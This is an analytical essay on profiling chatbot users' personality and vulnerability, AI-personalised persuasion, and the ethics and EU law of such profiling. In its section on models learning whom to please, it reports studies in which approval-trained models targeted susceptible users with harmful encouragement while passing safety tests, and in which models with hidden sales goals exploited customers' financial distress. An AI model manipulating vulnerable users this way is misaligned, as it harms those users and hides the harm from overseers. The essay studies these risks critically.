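People usually ask ChatGPT for help with tasks such as fixing spreadsheets rather than write about themselves. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real chats from 668 users and trained a model to sort the users into three classes on each trait. The model did better than guessing in some cases but not all. On chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44 per cent higher than the baseline. If the baseline were one in three, the model would be right 48 per cent of the time. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the best result for any trait was 61 per cent, and the model did better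 with longer histories. Heavy users, whom a company would most want to check, are therefore easier to profile.

A method can find real differences between groups and still fail as a screening test, as a study of depression shows. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the chats of 766 people, some with at least moderate symptoms and some without. Those with more symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness and their relationships, used it more late at night, and wrote "I" and absolute words more often. But when the researchers used language to predict each person's group, the area under the curve was 0.591. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. By comparison, the PQ-16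 reached 0.71 in São Paulo. Sehgal and colleagues call their result insufficient for screening and argue that nobody should treat chat histories as clinical screening data.

Depression is common and people often write about it openly. None of these studies tried to infer absorption, schizotypy or hypnotic suggestibility, which are less obvious in everyday requests to an AI.

Suppose a model could still estimate those traits about as well, with its estimates correlating at 0.3 with the true scores. If a trait correlated at 0.2 with belief change, and the estimate was related to belief change only through that trait, the estimate would correlate with belief change at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The tenth of users with the highest estimates would then include about 12 per cent of the people who change most, compared with 10 per cent by chance. A model trained directly on belief change might do better,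 because people's messages may predict their persuadability better than their personality scores do. The Italian study did something similar with a random forest, but only for self-reported change.

Another risk is mistaking a temporary state for a trait. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about them. They found that the feature tended to turn passing complaints into lasting descriptions. For example, it might record that a person has insomnia after they mention three bad nights before an exam. More than 95 per cent of the saved notes didn't follow an explicit request to remember something, though the researchers identified requests by matching key phrases and could have missed some. The data end in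 February 2026, and OpenAI has since changed how the memory works. If a company used notes like these to look for vulnerable people, some users would still be labelled long after the problem had passed.

### Watching the conversation itself

A company could look for current signs of trouble instead of traits. Au Yeung and colleagues list patterns that recur in reported cases or that they consider clinically relevant. People start with everyday uses and drift into unusual beliefs. They use the chatbot more and more, at the expense of sleep, work and relationships, and some begin to act on its "instructions". These are hypotheses that nobody has yet tested as a warning system.

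This method looks for the process that a trait is supposed to predict, so it doesn't depend on traits. It would not flag someone high in schizotypy who uses a chatbot for tax advice, but it would flag an ordinary person who hadn't slept for three days and had begun to believe they were receiving secret messages. It also detects the temporary causes that are so prominent in the case reports and that no personality questionnaire could reveal.

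Signs in a conversation can also be much more informative than a trait. In Scotland, a positive PQ-16 result was only about 1.45 times as common among people at risk as among others. Suppose a sign, such as announcing a secret mission, is 20 times as common among users who are becoming delusional as among other users. If 0.07 per cent of users are becoming delusional, one such sign raises the probability that a user is among them to 1.4 per cent, a second to 22 per cent and a third to 85 per cent. These figures assume that the signs are independent, but they often aren't. For example, a novelist with a deadline may stay up all night, send hundreds of messages and write about a secret mission.

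Researchers have begun to build tools for identifying at-risk users. Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes for what happens in delusional conversations with chatbots and found that 15.5 per cent of their participants' messages showed delusional thinking. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The gap between these figures exaggerates how easily a detector could tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones, because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose people with delusional conversations and the definitions differ. *DelusionEval* used a language model to apply 16 codes for chatbot behaviour to 589 conversation histories. None came from ordinary users, so the histories can't be used to estimate how often the method would wrongly flag such users.

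A detector can raise false alarms for many reasons. People write fiction, play roles, pray, joke, work night shifts and ask about a relative's delusions, and some people who say they are being followed are right. Late-night use isn't specific to psychosis, since it was also more common among people with symptoms of depression in the study by Sehgal and colleagues. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand will flag about 10 per cent of healthy users who send 100 messages in a week at least once, if its mistakes are random.

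The method also misses people. Someone may keep the strangest thoughts to themselves, or spread them across several chatbots. The young Danish man who wanted to protect Europe from tariffs mostly slept normally, so a detector that relied on sleeplessness might have missed him. Other cases develop too fast, as with Ms. A, who was in hospital within hours of the conversation in which her delusion took shape. A detector works only after signs appear, so it can at best catch a delusion early, whereas an accurate trait test, if one existed, could give a warning before the first message.

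Such a detector's accuracy is hard to measure. To find 100 cases in a random sample at a rate of 0.07 per cent, researchers would have to assess about 143,000 users. They would also have to agree on what counts as a case, which was hard even for the clinicians who coded the Human Line Project's reports.

Applying the detector to the chatbot's messages instead of the user's can avoid some of these difficulties. Unless the user is plainly writing fiction, a reply that confirms their claim to have a secret mission is bad whether they are delusional, joking or testing the system, so correcting it doesn't require guessing their state of mind.

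### What OpenAI does, and how well it works

According to its 2025 account, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to what psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment look like in a conversation. It uses them to train its models and measure their replies. ChatGPT also sends some sensitive conversations to models that OpenAI considers safer, directs people to crisis lines and suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups.

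Most of the accuracy figures in OpenAI's account measure the quality of the model's replies, not how many people in trouble the system overlooks or how many healthy people it flags. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who compared 677 replies found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from GPT-4o. These are large improvements, but newer models have since replaced all three, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about which replies were desirable.

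OpenAI has also built systems for particular groups. In September 2025 it announced that it would estimate from people's behaviour whether they were under 18, and treat them as minors when in doubt. Because teenagers aren't rare, a larger share of the people flagged would be flagged correctly than in a rarer group, given equally accurate tests. If 10 per cent of users were under 18, and a test had 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, half the people it flagged would be under 18. In the same month the company began alerting parents when a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress. A person reviews each case first, but OpenAI conceded that some alerts would be false alarms. In August it had said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact.

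How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what happens to the people it flags. A test with 90 per cent specificity may be good enough if they only get a more careful model for an evening. It would wrongly flag 99,930 healthy people in a million, but most of them would hardly notice. The same test would be useless for deciding whose family to call, because so many of the people it flagged would be healthy.

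## Using a person's traits to persuade them

A trait that predicts vulnerability too weakly to identify people at risk might still help a persuader choose whom to approach or what to tell each person, because false alarms matter less to someone who wants to exploit vulnerable people than to someone who wants to protect them. A company does harm when it calls the family of a user who isn't at risk, but an advertiser loses almost nothing by sending someone an ill-fitting message. A chatbot might also learn to treat susceptible people differently without anyone intending it.

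### Choosing whom to approach

Suppose a chatbot moves people by 5 points on average, its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a trait correlates with the effect at 0.2. If a persuader talks only to the 10% of people who score highest on the trait, the average effect rises to about 6.8 points. If the persuader has to estimate the trait from people's messages, and those estimates correlate with the true scores at 0.3, the average effect rises only to about 5.5 points.

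Talking only to the top tenth raises the average belief change per person but greatly reduces the total. Among 1,000 people, talking to everyone produces 5,000 points of belief change, while talking to the top tenth produces 680. Choosing targets makes sense when each conversation is expensive or risky, but chatbots have made conversations very cheap, so a political campaign might as well talk to everybody. A scammer has more reason to be selective, because every sceptical person they approach might report them.

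### Matching the message to the person

Matching messages to personality helps only if different people respond best to different messages. For example, one message might move extraverts by 6 points and introverts by 4, while another does the reverse. Giving each person the better message then moves everyone by 6 points, compared with an average of 5 if messages are assigned at random. If the same message works best for everyone, matching has no advantage, even if extraverts are easier to persuade.

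The best-known evidence for matching comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. Human opponents who received the details were no more persuasive than those who didn't.

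But that 81 per cent combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with that of knowing the person. Isolating the second requires comparing GPT-4's results with and without facts about the person. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant, but they report a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). After the correction, the odds were 49 per cent higher with the facts, with a margin of error from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with these facts can out-argue people, but it doesn't settle whether the facts helped.

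A much larger project suggests that personalisation helps a little. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers tried giving the model each person's starting opinion and reasons, and also trained models on such information plus nine demographic and political facts. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version of it added more than 1 point.

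Other changes increased persuasion much more than personalization did. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. For openly available models, a system that generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive also added 2.3 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared rhetorical strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the gain associated with two extra claims was larger than the gain from personalization. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

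Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their answers to earlier questions. In general, the AI's arguments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did about as well as the generic one. But the experiments could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

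A small benefit from matching would fit all three studies, so their results conflict less than they appear to. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points raises the odds of greater agreement by roughly 3 per cent, which is well within the debate experiment's margin of error.

### Does matching work better with personality?

Most of these experiments gave the AI participants' demographics and political opinions. Salvi and colleagues suggest that knowing psychological traits might make a persuader more effective. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, tested this in three studies with 618 people in China. GPT-4 wrote pairs of adverts, one for people high in a Big Five trait and one for people low in it, and participants rated which was more persuasive.

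The first study tested adverts for smartwatches and flu vaccines, matched to openness or conscientiousness. Matching worked in only one of the four combinations, vaccine adverts aimed at conscientious people. One possible reason is that the smartwatch adverts differed in substance as well as style. The version for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments, while the version for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and barely mentioned its functions, which open people might also care about.

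In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same core features in both versions. High and low scorers now differed in the expected direction in every combination, though the difference for smartwatches and conscientiousness was not quite significant. The third study extended the method to topics such as music festivals and disaster relief. Of its 18 tests, 16 were significant, with differences of about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations.

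Those differences don't mean that an advertiser would gain much from matching adverts to personality. Xu and colleagues compared a matching advert with one written for the opposite kind of person, and nobody read a generic advert. In the earlier example with extraverts and introverts, that comparison gives a difference of 2 points, although matching is only 1 point better than sending everyone the same advert. Participants also judged the two adverts side by side, which makes small differences in style easy to notice. Their preferences don't show whether either advert changed their beliefs.

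Some messages worked better whatever the reader's personality. For example, people tended to prefer the outgoing version of the festival advert, by about 0.7 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, even the more introverted half preferred it on average, so an advertiser would have done worse by sending them the introverted version than by ignoring personality and sending everyone the outgoing one.

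Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's seems to have even less effect. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an extroverted or introverted chatbot that argued for or against their view. People found a chatbot that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Sharing their personality had little or no effect, and introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less. A persuader who wants a user's trust may therefore gain more by agreeing with the user than by matching their personality.

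The strongest recent evidence for matching comes from a study of a financial decision. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similar stocks, discuss them with an AI that favoured a particular ranking, and rank them again. Matching the AI's style to people's personality made no reliable difference. Fitting its arguments to their demographics and values, while keeping the recommendation and evidence the same, increased the share who reconsidered from 35 to 59 per cent. These people felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to sway.

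| Study | What the AI used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Same AI without them | Odds of greater agreement 49% higher (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with other facts | Same AI without them | 0.43 points added to 8.5 |
| Argyle and colleagues | Answers to earlier questions | Generic message | No clear difference |
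| Xu and colleagues | One personality trait | Message for the opposite trait | Preferences 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations apart once both versions covered the same features |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics and values | Same advice without them | Odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking doubled |

The stock experiment may have had a large effect because people had no firm opinion about the three anonymous companies, so an argument about their own priorities could sway their choice, whereas voters already have opinions about immigration. But participants in *Personalized to Persuade* had no prior opinion about flood barriers in a fictional city either, and the personal touches that changed their confidence in the experts had no detectable effect on their decisions. The stock result also has a wide margin of error, from 1.2 to 3.4 times the odds, and needs repeating.

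Conversation may make profiles less useful too. A person who spends nine minutes arguing with a chatbot tells it what they care about, so even an "unpersonalised" chatbot can adapt its arguments. That might help explain why a profile added so little in the British experiments, but not why it added so little to the single messages that Argyle and colleagues tested. Over several days, familiarity with a chatbot may matter more than the information it has about a person. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days. For some, the chatbot had a summary of their answers to a long survey that included psychological questionnaires. Repeated use had more effect than this personalisation on how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice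 and shared information.

None of these studies matched messages to absorption, schizotypy or loneliness. Slightly adjusting a general argument about immigration for age and party is a poor test of how much someone could influence a person high in magical thinking by telling them that their dreams are messages.

### When a model learns whom to please

A model can learn to exploit susceptible people without any plan to do so, simply because they reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Most users approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the model encouraged something harmful. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them and encouraged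 their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Invented approval rates show why training can lead to this:

| What the chatbot does | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone's bad ideas | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only susceptible users' bad ideas | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

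Encouraging everyone would badly lower the chatbot's ratings, so training discourages it. Training for approval favours treating the two groups differently, because that earns slightly more approval than honesty does.

Williams and colleagues used fairly small models and simulated users, and they designed the susceptible users to approve of the harmful behaviour. Their experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, not that it has done so in a commercial chatbot. However, companies do use feedback from real users, as OpenAI did for its sycophantic update in April 2025. Mixing standard safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

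Later work shows that many current models will exploit a user's difficulties if a business just gives them a sales target. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option they wouldn't normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it had no sales target, but when it had one, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

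To test whether models targeted vulnerable people, the researchers changed one sentence in each customer's message to say that money was either extremely tight or not an issue. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries to push the hidden goal. Across the nine openly available models, money worries raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points, and distress raised it by 6.7. It made no difference when customers said they had nobody to talk to, so there was no sign that the models targeted isolated people. Two recent OpenAI models showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers, which suggests that developers can prevent it.

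Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether real customers would have followed the advice. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing a worse option five to eight times, though people still rated the advisers as helpful. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found, in experiments on public policy, finance and health, that how often a model tried to manipulate people didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded.

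A chatbot may treat people differently even without a sales target. *Social Priors* (2026) describes evidence that sycophancy depends on assumptions, often unstated, that a model makes about the user. The most common assumption is that the user wants validation. It is still a guess that models assume this more often about insecure people, but if they do, those people will get more flattery than others.

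### How an average can hide the harm

If a chatbot moved 2 per cent of its users 20 points towards a false belief and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be only 0.4 points, which looks harmless. The average benefit of personalisation in the British experiments was about the same size, though nothing suggests that a few people accounted for that benefit.

Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table, detecting an average effect of 0.4 points would take about 78,000 people. If researchers recruited only people they already knew to be susceptible, about 30 would be enough.

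Tests of the chatbot itself can miss concentrated harm for a similar reason. When only 2 per cent of simulated users were susceptible, the models that Williams and colleagues trained scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions rarely resembled those users' messages. A company tracking overall approval might even see it rise, as in the table above.

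Changing one sentence about the user and comparing the replies, as Jiang and colleagues did, is a much better way to find this behaviour, but testers have to guess which sentence to change. The researchers tested for distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to, so a model that had learned to exploit magical thinking could pass all their tests. They also trained a program to detect exploitative replies. Its area under the curve was 0.73 on a kind of vulnerability it hadn't seen, compared with 0.84 for a similar program trained on all four kinds.

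## The ethics and law of profiling users for vulnerability

The information that helps a persuader find suggestible users could also help a company protect them. The company might give these users a more cautious model or stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings. This would still be profiling, which means inferring personal characteristics from someone's data in order to treat them differently, and good intentions alone don't justify it.

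### The argument for protective profiling

The case for it has four premises:

1. Some users face serious harm from their conversations with a chatbot.
2. The company can foresee who they are.
3. It can act in a way that reduces the harm.
4. Acting costs the people it flags less than it saves.

Some users have almost certainly come to serious harm, though nobody knows how often the chatbot caused it. Predicting who will be harmed is much harder, because no known trait predicts belief change well. Delusions are also rare, so nearly everyone flagged for a high trait score would be a false alarm.

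The best reply is that a poor prediction can justify a cheap precaution. Doctors in England offer statins to people with a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, although nine in ten people at that threshold would get through the decade without one. What matters is whether

share of flagged people who would be harmed × share of that harm prevented × size of the harm

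is greater than the cost to each flagged person. Suppose 2 per cent of flagged users would otherwise have a psychotic episode lasting three months, and a more cautious model would prevent a quarter of these episodes. One flagged user in 200 then benefits, so the precaution is worthwhile if it burdens each of them less than about half a day of psychosis would. An evening with a slightly duller chatbot passes that test. A phone call to the user's employer doesn't.

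But the figure of a quarter is invented, and nobody has shown that flagging a user and changing the chatbot's behaviour prevents any illness. Doing so could backfire, because someone who feels their chatbot has turned cold may switch to one that agrees with everything they say.

Even if all four premises were true, the argument for profiling would need a fifth, that profiling protects people better than the alternatives do. If a change that applied to every user protected the vulnerable ones just as well, a company would have no reason to find out who they are. This fifth premise may be the hardest to defend.

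### Ten criteria for medical screening

Doctors have long had to decide when to look for illness in people who feel well. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, set out ten criteria for the World Health Organization that are still the usual starting point. A personality profile of chatbot users would do badly on most of them:

| Criterion (paraphrased) | Would a trait profile meet it? |
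|---|---|
| The problem is important | Yes for psychosis, though nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to it |
| An accepted treatment exists | Yes for psychosis, no for being easily influenced |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Not for the number of people a profile would flag |
| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Doubtful, since a trait isn't the early stage of an illness |
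| A suitable test exists | No |
| People find the test acceptable | Unknown |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | Only from case reports and a few chat logs |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No |
| The cost is in proportion to other spending on care | Scoring people is cheap, but following them up isn't |
| Screening continues over time | Yes, a company could update scores every day |

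These criteria may be too strict for mild measures. Wilson and Jungner were thinking of tests that lead to diagnosis and treatment, while a company may only want to change a software setting. But a company that restricts accounts or contacts relatives is making decisions about people's health and should meet something like a medical standard.

Screening also tends to expand. The British government's *Criteria for a population screening programme* tells planners to expect public pressure to widen eligibility and make tests more sensitive. A chatbot company would probably face the same pressure after every widely reported death. The obvious response would be to lower the cut-off, which would add many more false alarms than true cases.

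### The precedent of psychosis risk

Psychiatrists argued over a similar label before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, in 2013. The proposed diagnosis, "attenuated psychosis syndrome", was for people, usually young, with mild psychotic symptoms that might get worse. Supporters pointed out that these people were already distressed and looking for help. Opponents replied that most would never develop a psychotic disorder, but would have to live with a frightening label and might receive antipsychotic drugs they didn't need. The association put the diagnosis in a section for conditions that need more research.

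Later studies offered some evidence for each side. Lawrence Yang and colleagues (2015) found in a small sample that young people at high risk felt more shame about their symptoms than about the label, which suggests that opponents had overestimated the label's harm. But Nicolas Rüsch and colleagues (2015) found that young people who saw stigma as a greater threat were more likely to develop schizophrenia within a year. Fear of stigma may have contributed to the illness, or people who were already getting worse may have had more reason to fear stigma.

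The benefits have also been hard to demonstrate. Cathy Davies and colleagues (2018) compared treatments meant to prevent psychosis and found no clear evidence that any one worked better than the others. The clinics also miss most future patients. Olesya Ajnakina and colleagues (2017) found that, in part of South London, only about 4 per cent of people with a first episode of psychosis had previously attended the local service for people at risk.

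A chatbot company would have a weaker case than those clinics, whose patients have usually asked for help and been interviewed by a specialist. Even if the company prescribed no drugs and told no one about the label, the label can still change how a person is treated. If a chatbot became guarded whenever a flagged user mentioned something odd, the user might grow suspicious of it, and that suspicion would seem to confirm the flag. Au Yeung and colleagues worry that the term "AI psychosis" could make a syndrome seem established when the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Labeling users "vulnerable" in a company's database could likewise make their vulnerability seem established to the staff who use it.

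### Privacy and consent

People tell a chatbot about a bad week because they want advice, and they don't expect a psychological assessment. A company can respond to their messages without keeping them, but a trait profile is useful only if the company keeps it. Having to process every message therefore doesn't justify profiling users without their permission.

Asking for consent would remove much of this objection, but it would also make the profile less useful, because people who suspect the company of spying on them would be among the first to refuse. Profiling them secretly would be worse. Buck and Maheux found that some people at elevated risk of psychosis already think AI is trying to read or manipulate their thoughts, and a company that secretly profiled people and adjusted its replies to match would make that belief partly true.

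Another danger is that someone reuses the profile. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising to keep people's health information private and then sharing some of it with Facebook and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. *The Dynamics of Delusion* acknowledges that methods like its own could help someone profile vulnerable users or exploit them at their weakest moments.

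A company can reduce this danger by storing safety data separately, deleting it quickly and letting outsiders check. These precautions are sensible, but a new owner or a bad financial year could change what the company does with a list of its most persuadable customers.

### Unusual beliefs and unequal errors

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that you may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there's no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If they know about the danger and want to cross anyway, you may only warn them. Philosophers call this view soft paternalism, which permits interfering with a choice only when it isn't informed or voluntary.

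Someone in a manic episode who is about to spend their savings on a chatbot's prophecy may be like the person in Mill's example who starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. The comparison doesn't fit someone who has talked to spirits every week for thirty years and whose life is going well. Both people could score high on magical thinking, so a trait profile is a poor guide to when soft paternalism is justified.

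Defenders of profiling can reply that a cautious chatbot needn't argue with anybody's religion. It could discuss what a dream means in the user's own tradition without adding revelations of its own. That would be good behavior, but a profile could also affect conversations that have nothing to do with religion. If a flagged woman writes that her former husband is following her, the chatbot might treat this as paranoia because of her profile and suggest a psychiatrist when she needs the police. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads people to give someone's word less credit than it deserves.

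The errors would also affect some communities more than others. *The Dynamics of Delusion* warns that a classifier may easily mistake religious, figurative or joking statements for delusions. Suppose two congregations each have 10,000 members, 100 of them at risk, and a test finds 80 of those 100 in each congregation. Members of one congregation often talk about hearing God or sensing spirits, so the test wrongly flags 30 per cent of its healthy members, compared with 10 per cent in the other.

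| | Congregation that rarely mentions such experiences | Congregation that often does |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the test flags | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy people whom the test flags | 990 | 2,970 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 2.6% |

The company could use a higher cut-off for the second congregation, but it would then miss more of the members who need help, and it would have to record each user's religion, which is also sensitive. *The Dynamics of Delusion* recommends checking for unequal errors before using any such system, and giving people human review and a way to contest decisions. These safeguards would help people who know they have been flagged, so they are hard to combine with a secret profile.

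### Is vulnerability in the person?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to treat vulnerability as a trait of a person, as the argument so far has done. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that people are always vulnerable to someone in particular, with respect to something in particular. A patient is vulnerable to her surgeon during an operation, for example, but not when they play chess. Goodin concluded that the duty to protect her falls on the person whose actions she depends on.

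Martha Fineman (2008) objected to the idea of a separate vulnerable class for a different reason. In Fineman's view, vulnerability is universal, because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on institutions that can fail. This view makes it harder to look down on "the vulnerable", but it doesn't help much in deciding whom to help first. Florencia Luna (2009) suggested a compromise, in which people have layers of vulnerability that come and go with their circumstances. For example, a lonely student who has just lost a brother and hasn't slept has at least three layers, one of which would go away with sleep.

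Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds (2014) introduced the idea of pathogenic vulnerability, which arises when an attempt to help people makes them worse off. An example would be a list of suggestible users that was made to protect them and then leaked.

Natali Helberger and colleagues (2022) applied this thinking to technology. They argue that digital vulnerability comes from the relationship between a person and a system that can collect data about them, learn what works on them and redesign itself accordingly. Almost anyone could be vulnerable in the right circumstances. On this view, vulnerability is closest to *b*₃ in the earlier equation for chatbot experiments, which measures how a trait and the AI interact and can't be found by studying either one alone.

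*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which used simulated users with various mental health vulnerabilities, provides some evidence for the relational view. Chatbots behaved in more worrying ways with these users than with a simulated healthy adult who wanted the same things. The effect of a given vulnerability also depended on what the user wanted from the conversation. Because the users were simulated, this shows only that chatbots treat people differently, not that anyone is harmed as a result.

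The relational view weakens the case for starting with traits, because a company can change how sycophantic its chatbot is more easily than it can change a user's schizotypy. Traits still matter, since two people can respond differently to the same chatbot.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the exploitation distorts people's behaviour enough to cause significant harm, or to be reasonably likely to cause it, whether or not the company intended this. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

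The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than it may appear. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define disability as long-term impairments that, together with other barriers, keep people from participating fully in society. They explicitly exclude loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can experience it. They don't discuss most of the traits that psychologists study, but their definitions suggest these answers:

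| Characteristic | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Being a child or an older person | Yes |
| Schizophrenia or another lasting mental illness | Probably, as a disability |
| Schizotypal personality disorder | Probably, if it seriously limits the person's life |
| High schizotypy in a healthy person | Almost certainly not |
| Absorption, suggestibility or low need for cognition | No |
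| Loneliness | No |
| Several nights without sleep | No |
| Extreme poverty, or belonging to a religious minority | Yes |

So the law protects a medium in a minority religion from exploitation of vulnerabilities due to that status, but not a lonely person from exploitation of their loneliness. Even people on the list may not be protected. The airline customer whom a model steered towards a voucher worth $270 less than the refund might be poor enough to qualify, but that loss may not be "significant harm". The guidelines do, however, allow for the same harm being worse for a vulnerable person.

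Article 5(1)(a) fills part of the gap. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead to significant harm. The victim doesn't have to belong to any particular group. The Commission accepts that exploiting loneliness could fall under this ban, and gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. When manipulation is tailored to one person, authorities may consider its effect on that person instead of on an average user.

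Ordinary sycophancy fits this ban less well. A chatbot may agree with a delusion without any plan to manipulate anyone, and under the guidelines, incidental false statements may not count as deception if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. A change of belief also isn't enough unless it leads the person to do something they otherwise wouldn't have.

Neither ban stops a company from profiling people in order to protect them, but a company may have a legal reason to avoid doing so. Under the guidelines, a provider isn't responsible for harm from outside causes that it couldn't reasonably foresee, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in their own life. A company that had scored that user as high-risk would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

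### Health data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a greater obstacle to protective profiling. It bans the processing of data about health, religion and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban also covers information that reveals such things indirectly. A score for psychosis risk is therefore almost certainly health data, even if a company calculates it from chats that never mention health. A score for need for cognition probably isn't, and one for absorption or loneliness may or may not be, depending on what the company uses it to infer.

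The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect the life of someone who cannot consent. That might cover an emergency, but it can hardly justify scoring millions of healthy people in advance. Facebook left out the EU when it began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk in 2017.

The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Switching someone to a more careful model for an evening probably doesn't count as significant, but locking them out of an AI companion they depend on might. If such a decision uses health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If it relies on consent, it must also let the person ask for human review and contest the decision.

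The EU is now revising these rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition of personal data, but they must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

### What the EU may add

EU consumer law comes closer than the AI Act to naming a personality trait, because its current test for vulnerable consumers includes "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace that law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new test would keep credulity and add misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair a person's judgement. A recent death in the family might well qualify, so the test would cover temporary states as well as lasting traits. The law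 would apply only to commercial practices, so it may not cover a chatbot that encourages a delusion without selling anything.

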